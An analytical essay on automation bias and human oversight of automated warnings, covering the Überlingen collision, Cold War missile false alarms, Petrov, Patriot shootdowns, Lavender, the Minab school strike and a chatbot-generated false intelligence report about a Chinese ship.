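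A controller in Zurich noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seconds later, the Tupolev's TCAS instructed its crew to climb, while the Boeing's TCAS instructed its crew to descend. The Boeing's pilots followed their system at once. On the Tupolev, the co-pilot pointed out that TCAS was calling for a climb, but the controller repeated his order and the crew continued down. Both aircraft were therefore descending when they collided less than a minute after the controller's first instruction, killing all 71 people on board.

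The controller did not know about the TCAS instructions because his screen did not show them. He was also working alone at two workstations while a colleague rested. Maintenance work had disabled the visual collision warning on his radar display and the main telephone lines. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger on their equipment and tried to call him, but could not get through.

The Tupolev crew had reasons other than algorithm aversion to follow the controller over TCAS. They heard the controller first and had already begun to descend, and he was urging them to hurry. Their operating manual described controllers' instructions as the most important means of avoiding a collision and TCAS as an additional aid, whereas Western crews generally learned to follow TCAS over the controller. In their 2004 report, the German investigators listed the crew's manoeuvre against TCAS among the immediate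 causes. But they also blamed the instructions on TCAS from international bodies, national authorities, the manufacturer and airlines, which they found incomplete and partly contradictory.

Either adviser would probably have prevented the collision if both crews had given it priority. If both had followed TCAS, one aircraft would have climbed and the other descended. If both had put the controller first, the Tupolev would have descended while the Boeing, which had no order to change height, stayed level. The aircraft collided because the crews followed different advisers. Even a crew that correctly judged which adviser was usually more accurate would also have needed to know which one the other crew would obey.

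A similar conflict had occurred in January 2001, when two Japan Airlines aircraft narrowly avoided colliding after one crew followed a controller's mistaken instruction to descend while TCAS called for a climb. In November 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN body that sets aviation standards, made explicit its rule that pilots must follow a TCAS instruction to climb or descend even if it conflicts with a controller's order. Engineers later improved the software's ability to reverse its instructions when one aircraft moves the wrong way, since a crew may still disobey the rule.

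## False missile alarms and the Patriot shootdowns

Officers in missile-warning centres have sometimes had only a few minutes to decide whether a computer's report of a nuclear attack was real. In several Cold War alarms, they rightly held back. In 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft that the system had labelled as missiles. Most of the officers who held back could compare the warning with separate sensors, but the Patriot crews had very little to compare the system's label with. The Cold War alarms are therefore weaker evidence than people often suggest that human judgment is the best protection against a faulty machine.

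### Two kinds of sensor

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian headquarters in Colorado, analysed data from satellites and radars and sent the results to three other command posts. These were Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and a reserve centre in Maryland. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two senators (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), describes how this network distinguished real launches from false alarms.

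Satellites detected the heat of a missile's motor soon after launch, and ground radars detected the missile itself some minutes later. Other sources of heat could cause a false satellite detection, but the radars would then detect no missile. The satellites and the newer radars for detecting submarine-launched missiles also sent their data directly to all four command posts, so officers outside NORAD could compare its analysis with that data.

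Requiring both kinds of sensor to agree prevents many false alarms, but it also means missing more real threats. If a tunnel operator has two independent alarms of the accuracy assumed earlier and acts only when both go off, she will respond in 0.04% of fire-free checks but miss almost 10% of fires. That is a bad tradeoff in a tunnel but a good one when a mistaken response could start a nuclear war. Waiting for the second sensor also takes time. An intercontinental missile needed about 30 minutes to arrive, but one launched from a submarine could arrive sooner and destroy the command posts.

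Officers discussed doubtful data in conference calls at three levels. Duty officers handled the first, senior commanders joined the second, and the third would have brought in the president. Between January 1979 and June 1980, they held 147 first-level conferences, about two a week, on detections that might have threatened North America. Hart and Goldwater list four alarms that reached the second level and none that reached the third. Two of the four began when sensors detected real events, a falling rocket body and a Soviet training launch. The other two began inside NORAD's own equipment.

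### An exercise on the live screens

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass missile attack. Software simulating a Soviet attack was running in a test of NORAD's computers, and the simulation somehow reached the live display. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a National Security Archive collection of declassified documents, corrects newspaper reports that someone had loaded the wrong tape. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

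The computers automatically passed the warning to other command centres. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, explains that the warning was convincing because the data had the pattern of an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and missiles. It also appeared in more than one place, so it didn't look like a local fault. But the matching screens all repeated NORAD's output, so they didn't independently confirm the attack.

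Officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed within a minute that the warning did not match the direct sensor data, according to an account Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote for President Jimmy Carter, which Odom (1979) forwarded in a White House memorandum, *NORAD False Alarm*. The satellites were working normally and had detected no launches. The radars were also working and showed no submarine missiles, although NORAD's display showed more than 200 on their way. Senior officers held a second-level conference and judged the warning false in under six minutes.

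By then, ten fighters had taken off, along with the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war. The president was not aboard. Brown assured Carter that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert. A later posting by the National Security Archive is hard to reconcile with Brown's account. According to its headline, eight minutes after the screens had shown 1,400 missiles, NORAD concluded that an attack was under way. If so, the officers at NORAD took longer to reject their display than Brown told the president, even though the sensors contradicted it.

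### A message full of 2s

A faulty 46-cent chip caused the next false alarms, in May and June 1980. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message to show that the lines were working. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the numbers of missiles. The chip was in the equipment that prepared these messages, and it began replacing zeros with 2s at random.

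The first false display, on 28 May, lasted six seconds, and nobody acted on it. The second came at 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memorandum from Brown to Carter, gives most of these timings, and Hart and Goldwater describe some of the officers' actions.

| Minutes from first display | What the screens showed | What officers did |
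|---|---|---|
| 0 | SAC: 2 submarine missiles, then 200. No warning elsewhere | SAC called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch |
| Under 2 | SAC's warning soon cleared | SAC sent crews to their aircraft to start the engines, then had them shut down but stay aboard |
| 6 | SAC: 2,020 land-based missiles | |
| 12 | Pentagon: 200 missiles, then 220 that had supposedly landed already | The Pentagon called a first-level conference, then a second-level one |
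| 32 to 33 | | The conference ended, then SAC's alert |

Officers told the senators that they had recognised the error within minutes because the sensors showed nothing, the computer's missile counts did not develop as they would in a real attack, and the counts differed between command posts. The sensor readings were on the same boards as the counts, so nobody had to look for the contrary evidence.

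Two of these clues existed only because the fault was random. If the chip had sent every post data showing the same plausible attack, as the exercise software had done in November, only the sensors would have shown that the alarm was false.

NORAD's answer to SAC's call was correct partly by luck. The faulty chip was in the equipment that sent messages out, and NORAD's own screens received their data by another route. In November, the false attack had appeared on NORAD's screens, so the same call would have reached people looking at the same error. A second opinion helps only if the person giving it has information the error has not affected. In both alarms, the direct feed from the sensors provided such information.

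The best-known story about the November 1979 alarm may actually describe the alarm of 3 June. Robert Gates, who later became CIA director, wrote that Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, received a call at three in the morning about 250 missiles, then another about 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning the president when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dates these calls to November, but the hour fits the June alarm better. So does the figure of 2,200, because a chip was turning zeros into 2s during that alarm. Gates was also repeating what Brzezinski had told him.

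### Cheap steps and automatic ones

SAC started its bombers' engines even though NORAD had no sign of an attack. SAC's duty officer had standing instructions to alert the crews at any indication of one, whatever he believed. This was defensible under the threshold rule. Starting the engines did little harm and did not commit anyone to a nuclear strike, but any bomber still on the ground when missiles landed would be lost, so even a small chance of attack justified the step.

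A false alarm is more dangerous if the other side is watching. After the June alarms, journalists asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet officers might see an American alert on their own warning systems and respond in kind. One official would not assure them that this couldn't happen, and said he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good. Two countries' warning systems can therefore react to each other like linked software, because each side may treat the other's precautions as evidence of a threat. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had already complained to Carter that the November alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger."

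Procedure also escalated the response to the false warning further than anyone's belief in it justified. According to Hart and Goldwater, the Pentagon duty officer called the second-level conference on 3 June partly to end the incident by making sure everyone knew there was no threat. But such a conference automatically led Pacific Command to prepare its airborne command post for take-off. The aircraft took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack.

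Three days later, the fault returned while NORAD was trying to reproduce it. A software change meant to stop false messages didn't work, and SAC's crews started their engines again. This time NORAD immediately reported that it had no confidence in the displays. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that officers kept the alarm from reaching the second level, and SAC ended its alert after 17 minutes.

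NORAD then changed the network as well as the chip. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, describes a new test message that no longer resembles an attack warning, a display that shows NORAD what it is sending to others, and a separate test centre costing $16 million. SAC also told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data before alerting the crews.

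Officials disagreed about how safe the network had been. Hart and Goldwater thought the people in it had worked properly and that the country had not come close to nuclear war. In later testimony to Congress, GAO said that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions." Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argued that the alarms could have turned out worse during a period of tension or a Soviet missile test. His worry was realistic, because Soviet forces had launched four submarine missiles in training on 15 March 1980, and one had seemed to threaten the United States. If the chip had failed that day, officers who checked the satellites would have seen real launches.

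### Petrov's five missiles

Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a Soviet warning centre near Moscow, had less to check. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new satellite system showed one missile launch from the United States and then four more. Petrov decided that the alarm was false. Investigators later attributed the alarm to sunlight reflecting off high clouds, which the satellites had registered as heat from rocket motors.

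Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, writes that Petrov chose not to alert his superiors. By Petrov's own account, he did telephone them, but to report a malfunction. The difference matters because other people could have questioned that report, just as they could have questioned a report of a real attack. Whether he "saved the world", as some say, depends on what those people would have done if he had reported an attack.

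Petrov later gave several reasons for doubting the alarm. He had learned to expect that an American first strike would use a great many missiles, so five made no sense to him. He also knew that the system was new and did not fully trust it. Ground radars showed nothing, but they could not detect missiles below the horizon, so for the first several minutes this was little evidence against an attack. During that time, he had only the kind of sensor that had raised the alarm.

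Some invented figures can illustrate his reasoning about the number of missiles. Suppose he at first thought a real attack and a false alarm were equally likely. If a real attack would begin with so few missiles one time in 50, and a faulty system would show so few half the time, the chance of an attack falls to about 4%. The argument is sound only if he was right about American plans. Soviet planners also feared a sudden strike on their country's leaders, which might have needed few missiles.

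A retired Soviet general confirmed in the 1990s that the alarm had happened. Petrov's reasons, his uncertainty and much of the detail about what he did come from interviews he gave years later, in which he said he had never been completely sure. There is no particular reason to think he was lying, but he may have misremembered. The pilots in the 1998 cockpit study misremembered their instruments after a single simulated flight, and Petrov was describing a few minutes of extreme stress more than a decade later, when he already knew he had been right.

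In 1981 the KGB, the Soviet Union's main intelligence service, told officers abroad to look for signs of a surprise nuclear attack, in an operation known as RYAN or VRYAN. It also had a computer model that used thousands of weighted measurements to compare Soviet and American strength. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain, later said that because Moscow had asked for alarming reports, he and his colleagues sent them without believing them. It isn't clear how much these reports influenced the model's results rather than human analysts in Moscow. But they could not have been an independent check on the fear of an attack, because that fear had determined what the officers looked for.

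### Two friendly aircraft

The Patriot system detects and tracks objects with radar, classifies them and guides missiles to destroy them. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews had the job of stopping ballistic missiles. They could also defend their batteries against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal, but they were not assigned to shoot down aircraft. A crew therefore had no reason to fire on an allied jet unless the software misclassified it as a missile, in which case they might have to fire at once.

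The first aircraft shot down, in March, was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. According to the board of inquiry findings that Britain's Ministry of Defence published in 2004, the Patriot software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile because of the way it was flying. The Patriot crew queried the aircraft's transponder and got no answer, probably because of a power failure in the Tornado's equipment. Their battery had no direct voice or data link to its battalion headquarters. The crew believed they were the target and had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing both airmen.

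The inquiry found that the software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world when they should have matched the threat from Iraq. It also found that the crew's training had not prepared them to recognise false alarms. The inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the Tornado would probably have changed course and the software would have classified it differently.

In April, a Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18 fighter and killed its pilot. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* identifies him as Lieutenant Nathan White. The Patriot system had classified a target as a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), interference had created a false missile track, and an officer ordered the crew to make the launchers ready. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready, although nobody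 had ordered a launch. If this account is right, the crew had delegated the decision to fire, apparently without realising it, rather than deferred to a recommendation.

In a third incident, a human made the wrong identification, and no one died. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that a Patriot radar mistakenly tracked another American fighter, whose pilot took the radar for part of an enemy missile battery and attacked it.

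### What the Defense Science Board found

The Defense Science Board (2005), an advisory committee to the Pentagon, reviewed all three incidents and warned that there was often too little data to establish their exact causes. It also judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight confirmed successes and one probable success.

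Allied aircraft made some 41,000 flights in the same month as those nine missiles. If the software had mistaken just one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false warnings alongside the nine real ones. Nearly a third of its missile warnings would then have been wrong, so a crew could have good reason to doubt a warning even from a very accurate classifier.

The same arithmetic applies to a missing identification signal. The board found that the main identification system, Mode IV, had performed "very poorly", as it had in many earlier exercises. If it had failed on only 1% of flights, about 410 friendly aircraft would have given no reply, many times the number of enemy missiles. A missing reply was therefore weak evidence that a target was hostile, and crews who treated it as confirmation of the software's label were relying on a second unreliable source to check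 the first.

Most crews also could not get much help from elsewhere. The board wrote that people tended to assume Patriot, Aegis ships and radar aircraft routinely shared and matched their tracks, but the links and software for doing so did not exist. A battery's closest connection was to its own battalion, and that connection was sometimes weak. The American officers in 1980 had several links that carried the same error, but they could also check direct sensor feeds and call colleagues. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had too few links to find out whether anyone else had identified the aircraft as friendly.

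The board recommended repairing Mode IV, setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft and giving operators more control. The corridors would provide independent evidence, since a crew can see where an aircraft is even if its transponder is broken. Giving operators more control would help less by itself. If they must approve each launch but have only the software's label and the lack of a transponder signal to go on, they have no better grounds for refusing than before. In Skitka's flight experiments, adding a second person to watch the same instruments did not reduce errors.

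### Patriot and Aegis

The Navy's Aegis system can do much the same things as the Army's Patriot. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn and colleagues compare how the Army used Patriot with how the Navy used Aegis.

| | Patriot, US Army | Aegis, US Navy |
|---|---|---|
| Software identifies targets | Available | Available |
| Software recommends a target and a person fires | Available | Available |
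| Software fires unless a person stops it | Available, and the default in Army guidance from 2002 | Available |
| Identifying an aircraft in practice | Operators tended to trust the system | Several trained sailors take part |
| Training | Critics described rote drills | Placed responsibility on the crew and warned of faulty equipment |

The authors conclude that the Army's choices encouraged automation bias. They write that in some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was not in automatic mode and a person approved an attack on a misidentified target. They quote a researcher who called a semi-automatic system with poorly trained staff "de facto a fully automated system." A system's official operating mode therefore doesn't show how much its operators decide.

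But the Army chose its default because, as it noted in its guidance, crews had very little time to respond to a ballistic missile. A person who stopped to consider each one might have let some through. The policy suited a heavy missile attack, but not a war with over 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile.

The comparison between the Patriot incidents and the USS *Vincennes*, whose crew misreported what Aegis showed, is too small to establish which policy is safer. The *Vincennes* case shows that a larger human role doesn't prevent disaster, but it can't show how well sailors do when they deliberately overrule the system. A warship also has a bigger team and a different task from a Patriot battery in the desert, so the two services' records would probably have differed even under identical rules.

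### Whether judgment saved the day

Petrov's best argument for doubting his alarm would not have helped the Patriot crews. He reasoned that five missiles were too few for a nuclear first strike, but a single missile diving at a radar is just what an attack on a Patriot battery looks like. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide, with their own lives at risk and no working identification signal from the aircraft. A sceptical officer might have held fire, and the inquiry thought that a short delay would probably have saved the aircraft, but the same officer would also have held fire against a real missile.

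Judgment still mattered in the American alarms. Someone had to compare the warning with the sensors that showed nothing and be willing to act on the difference, and someone at SAC had to decide that the engines could be shut down. But these officers judged doubtful detections about twice a week, had colleagues to consult and could start with a cautious, reversible step. Petrov's case is the only one of these in which a person rejected the warning without a useful second sensor, and one success can't show how often such judgments are right.

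People also remember these alarms because they were false. On 7 December 1941, radar operators in Hawaii reported a large formation of aircraft approaching. The officer who took the call thought they were American bombers due from California and told the operators not to worry. The aircraft were Japanese and on their way to Pearl Harbor. His reasoning resembled Petrov's, since both men had a new detection system and an expectation that made its report seem unlikely. People who argue for human judgment rarely cite his mistake or the nine Iraqi missiles that Patriot crews engaged while trusting their software.

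The American record has the same gap, because every warning of an attack on North America in 1979 and 1980 was false. An officer who dismissed them all without looking would have made no mistakes. Hart and Goldwater noted that an air of confusion remained on 3 June even after officers had recognised the error, and asked whether the officers could have dealt with a real attack that began with false data. Brown told Carter he was determined not to let repeated false alarms cause officers to ignore a real warning.

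## AI-assisted targeting and intelligence in Gaza and Iran

Official investigators examined the *Vincennes*, the Patriot shootdowns and the American false alarms, and much of what they found is public. Three recent military cases involving AI have no comparable public record. They are Israel's use of a system called Lavender to mark people as suspected militants in Gaza, the American strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab, and a false intelligence report that nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship. Most of the detail comes from anonymous sources who spoke to journalists. Some of them took part in the events or investigated them, so they may be well informed but may also want to shift the blame.

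| | Official statements and findings | What rests on unnamed sources | What is disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lavender, from October 2023 | Israel says its analysts use a database that cross-references intelligence | Officers approved names after about 20 seconds | Whether the system itself picked out suspected militants |
| Minab, 28 February 2026 | The Pentagon is investigating; UN investigators hold the United States responsible | A mislabelled record, warnings that commanders set aside, and too much trust in software | American responsibility, and whether the software was at fault |
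| Chinese ship, spring 2026 | None; the Pentagon did not respond to questions | The whole account | No official version exists to compare it with |

### Lavender

In April 2024, the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine published an investigation by Yuval Abraham based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They described Lavender as a machine-learning system that scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. Early in the war, it marked as many as 37,000 people. Officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. Keating, summarising the investigation, writes that personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" despite evidence that the system was wrong as much as 10% of the time.

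The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said its analysts must independently check that each target is lawful. The officers' account of the checks doesn't strictly contradict this, because an army can require a thorough check while its officers do a 20-second one. But the two accounts conflict on whether the software scored people. The rate at which officers rejected names would help show how thorough the checks were. If one name in ten was wrong and the checks were thorough, officers should have rejected thousands.

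A 20-second check for a man's voice or name can catch only one kind of mistake, a woman listed in place of a man. It can't show that a civilian has the same name as a fighter or has inherited a fighter's phone. So the officers making these checks hardly assessed the evidence, and Abraham's sources gave different reasons for this. One said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He was deferring to the system, and his reason wasn't foolish. But the sources also said that the army approved the use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding about 90% of them correct. If so, commanders knew the error rate and accepted it. An officer who then approved names quickly was following a policy, and training him to be more sceptical would not have changed that policy.

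Commanders also chose the score above which Lavender marked someone as a militant. According to the same sources, the number of people marked kept changing because it depended on this threshold. Lowering the threshold adds names that are less reliable than those already on the list. In a hypothetical example, the 20,000 people with the highest scores are correctly marked 95% of the time and the next 17,000 only 84% of the time. The whole list is still about 90% accurate, but nearly one in six of the added names is wrong. An officer who has heard only the 90% figure will trust the added names too much, even if he trusts the list as a whole no more than that figure justifies.

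### A school in a target database

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab and its grounds. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, which draws on interviews with officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation, reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children. WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026), an interview with a reporter from Drop Site News, gives a count of at least 156 dead, 120 of them children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died.

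The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. President Trump at first blamed Iran without evidence, and in July he said nobody would ever be able to say what had happened. But a preliminary American assessment found that the United States was "likely" responsible and had not hit the school intentionally, according to CBS News' *House Democrats file articles of impeachment against Hegseth*. UN investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime, and wrote that the American failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence".

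The school stood on land that was once part of a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. According to SAN, satellite images show a single compound in 2013, but by 2016 the school had a fence and a separate entrance. A 2018 image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. These changes were visible in commercially available images, and the school operated openly.

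The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reports that at least one American analyst wrote a remark about the site in a digital intelligence tool in 2019. The tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets, and nobody passed the remark to commanders. Analysts reviewed the building several more times over the following years, but nobody corrected the database. The article attributes all of this to unnamed people familiar with the investigation.

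| System | Its job | Its part in the strike, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| MIDB, a database from the 1980s | Official source for targets worldwide | Still had the site as a military facility |
| MARS, its intended replacement | The same job with more automation | Years behind schedule, and also held old intelligence |
| A separate intelligence tool | Storing analysts' remarks | Held the 2019 remark, with no link to the official database |
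| Maven Smart System | Combining data and helping to plan operations | Took in the site with its old label; the site became a recommended target for the first day |

People often have to update MIDB by hand. In 2020 GAO, Congress's auditor, described its deficiencies as long-standing, yet a Pentagon targeting document revised in April 2026 still treats it as the authority. The same database supplies both the target lists and the no-strike lists, which name places that forces must not strike. To a planner, checking the Minab site against the no-strike list would have felt like an independent check, but it would probably have turned up no objection, because both lists depended on a database that recorded the site as a military facility.

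MARS might not have helped even if it had arrived on time. It is meant to introduce more automation, but moving an outdated entry to a new database does not correct it. To correct the school's record, someone had to look at a recent picture and change the label, or the analyst's remark had to reach the person who could change it.

Analysts had not finished updating the Iranian targets when the war began. They updated mobile and higher-threat sites first, Aydogan (2026) reports, citing CNN. This order made some sense because a missile launcher can move in an hour, but the use of a fixed building can also change. The intelligence agencies had faced a similar problem in 2017, when relations with North Korea worsened and they began updating several thousand old targets there. The most important ones alone took more than a year.

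### Warnings and expectations

The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, combines more than 150 data inputs so that commanders can choose targets and run operations from one place. Before the attack on Iran, it cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes. Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation told journalists that some personnel at US Central Command (Centcom), which carried out the strikes, relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence behind each target. It isn't clear why they expected this.

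If that account is right, Maven gave no warning about the school, and the staff took this as a sign that the record was sound. Relying on the absence of a warning is reasonable only when the system checks for the danger in question.

In July, CNN gave a different account. Three sources told it that the Pentagon's targeting systems did carry warnings that some of the Iranian records were out of date and needed review, and that senior commanders approved some of the strikes anyway. Two of them said commanders had acted out of "expediency" while rushing to build target lists, and that this directly contributed to the strike on the school. According to Common Dreams' *US Strike on Iranian School Came After Commanders 'Bypassed Warnings'*, one source also told CNN that officials "knew within days how the mistake happened".

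In CNN's account, the commanders rejected a correct warning, which is nearly the opposite of trusting software too much. Both accounts could still be true. Aydogan describes the warnings as part of the Pentagon's "target-development platform" without calling it Maven. Commanders may have seen the warnings there, while other staff later looked at the same targets in Maven and assumed it would have caught any problem. Someone who saw a warning may also have ignored it because they expected Maven to catch the errors that mattered. No published evidence shows who saw the warnings or who viewed the targets in Maven.

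The right training for officers depends on which account is closer to the truth. If staff assumed nothing was wrong because Maven raised no warning, they need to learn what Maven doesn't check. If commanders ignored warnings, teaching them to doubt software in general could make them more likely to ignore the next one.

The warnings may also have been easy to dismiss because they were so common. CNN reported that much of the intelligence behind the first targets was more than ten years old. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 targets carry a warning, and that five of those 500 have since become schools, clinics or homes. Only 1% of the warnings then point to a real mistake, so a commander in a hurry may feel safe approving any one of the targets. But if he approves all 500, he will order strikes on five civilian buildings. Even if a 1% chance might not justify removing a military target from the list,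 it is reason enough to look at a photograph of the site.

Palantir denies that Maven was at fault. A spokesperson told the Los Angeles Times that the company was not responsible for the quality of the data in Maven or for detecting flaws in it. Two people familiar with Palantir's Pentagon contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data, but added that users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract defines them. If Palantir's statement is accurate, Maven worked as agreed, but its users may still have misunderstood its limits.

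### Deference, haste and missing staff

Maven did not produce the wrong label, which could also have misled planners working from paper lists. The earliest of the reported failures, and probably the easiest to prevent, was the missing link between the 2019 remark and MIDB. It involved no deference to software. People had noticed the change, but the organisation had no dependable way to get their observation into MIDB.

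Haste mattered later, because the Trump administration wanted an overwhelming assault in which American and Israeli forces would hit Iran before it could respond. More than 1,000 targets came under attack in the first 24 hours. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that the order had shortened the time for finalising targets. Washington set this deadline itself, whereas a Patriot crew had about a minute because it thought a missile was coming. One person spending ten minutes comparing each of 1,000 targets with a recent image would have needed about 167 hours, or roughly a working week for four people. That estimate is crude, because some sites would have needed new images or much longer study. But the Minab school had playground markings visible from space, so someone taking a short look would have had a fair chance of questioning the target.

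Military doctrine also provides for "target vetting", in which officials review new imagery and any disagreements about what a target is. Vetting is optional, but a former senior intelligence official said it would be "unthinkable" to skip it for the opening day of a war. The Los Angeles Times reports that Centcom vetted targets before the campaign, so if the school was among them, the vetting failed too.

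The Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm might have provided another check, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut most of them by about 90%, and Centcom's team had gone from ten people to one. Officials later refilled a handful of the posts for the Iran campaign, but nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site. The officials attributed this partly to the cuts and partly to a decision to leave the team out of planning. Such reviews were routine but not mandatory, and it is unclear whether one would have identified the school.

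Deference to Maven is therefore one of several reported causes, and the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the wrong record because it rests on officials' summaries of what some personnel expected. In the life-support experiments, Manzey and colleagues could check a log of every reading each student had opened. Maven may keep similar logs, but nobody has published any. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether an officer trusted the recommendation, skimmed it or never had time to open the file. The planners also didn't have all the contrary facts within reach. They could, at least in principle, have checked commercial images of the school, but the analyst's remark was in a tool they may never have seen.

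Maven may have contributed most by making the schedule possible. If staff had needed hours to assemble each list, they might have proposed fewer targets or asked for more time, and someone would have spent longer on each record. The software sped up assembling the list but not checking whether each entry was still true. This effect would exist even if every officer had judged Maven's recommendations perfectly.

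### Changes to Maven and the unpublished investigation

After the strike, Palantir gave Maven new functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, including ones that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work said the functions had already caught some anomalies. That is encouraging but hard to evaluate without knowing how many errors they missed or how many sound targets they flagged. They also depend on the records they can read, so if every record in Maven lists the site as a naval facility, they will find no inconsistency. Comparing the records with an outside source would be more useful. Some targeting experts suggest automatic checks against public sites such as Google Maps, with a person reviewing any mismatch.

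Some Centcom staff reportedly relied on a check that Maven didn't perform. Maven now performs one, so they have better grounds for relying on it, but they may assume that it covers more than it does. Staff would need to know which records Maven re-examines and how old those records are.

The Pentagon has not published its findings. According to CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026), the first two stages of a standard damage assessment were complete within a week and indicated that the United States had hit the school. The third stage, in which analysts examine all the available imagery and intelligence, had not begun by early July. CNN's sources thought this stage could have run alongside the separate investigation the Pentagon announced in March. A US official disagreed, saying the investigation was meant to replace that stage and had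 to be independent of every agency involved in the strike. The sources also said that Centcom had allowed only a handful of officers to see what investigators learned from interviews, although commanders still launching strikes could have used it to avoid similar mistakes.

Investigators submitted their findings to Centcom in April. The US official said the delay since then was due to the need to look further into failures that went back years. In October, sources told Bloomberg that senior Pentagon officials intended to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest but had not settled on a date, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Both houses of Congress were considering provisions to force the report's release. On 22 November, after the elections, 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий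 завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian summary of reporting by The Atlantic, still described the causes of the strike as undisclosed.

### The Chinese ship

Nobody died in the third case, and software played a larger part in the original mistake. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, wrote for CNN that a false intelligence report had circulated in the American military that spring, during the war with Iran, stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Many outlets repeated the story, but they all relied on CNN, so their coverage does not corroborate it.

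According to Ynetnews, an analyst at Special Operations Command received intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest from the command's Pacific headquarters in Hawaii and entered it into a chatbot. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts from government databases and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

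Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, writes that four sources told CNN the military had begun preparing to intercept the ship, and two said that armed personnel were getting ready to board. Military aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the planned intercept, officials looked more closely at the report behind it, discovered that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called off the operation. One source called the report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war". Whether it nearly led to war depends on how China would have reacted, which nobody can test. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, so outsiders don't know whether the chatbot mistook a similar material for a dangerous one or invented the connection.

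The origin of the claim probably became unclear in two steps. First, the chatbot merged the manifest, public information and intercepts into one conclusion, so a reader could no longer easily tell which source supported the identification, or whether any did. The analyst still knew that a chatbot had produced the conclusion, but the second use of AI hid this from later readers because the finished report looked like any other. Officers who received it treated it as regular intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*. Shi and colleagues found similar confidence laundering between language models, but here the final readers were people with aircraft and boarding teams.

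Keating thinks the incident looks like textbook automation bias. That may be true of the analyst, if the manifest or another source at hand contradicted the chatbot and the analyst ignored it. It doesn't fit the officers who prepared the operation. They apparently didn't know that AI had been involved, so they could not have trusted the report more because it came from a machine. They trusted a familiar format and the colleague behind it. Warning them about the weaknesses of chatbots would have achieved little unless the report had also listed a chatbot as its source.

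Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always left out where their data came from and how uncertain it was. She thinks AI makes this worse because people can become confident more easily while seeing less of the underlying data. Her point seems right. A careless analyst could have guessed wrongly about a manifest without AI, but the second use of AI removed much of the work of writing a convincing report, during which the analyst might have noticed a gap.

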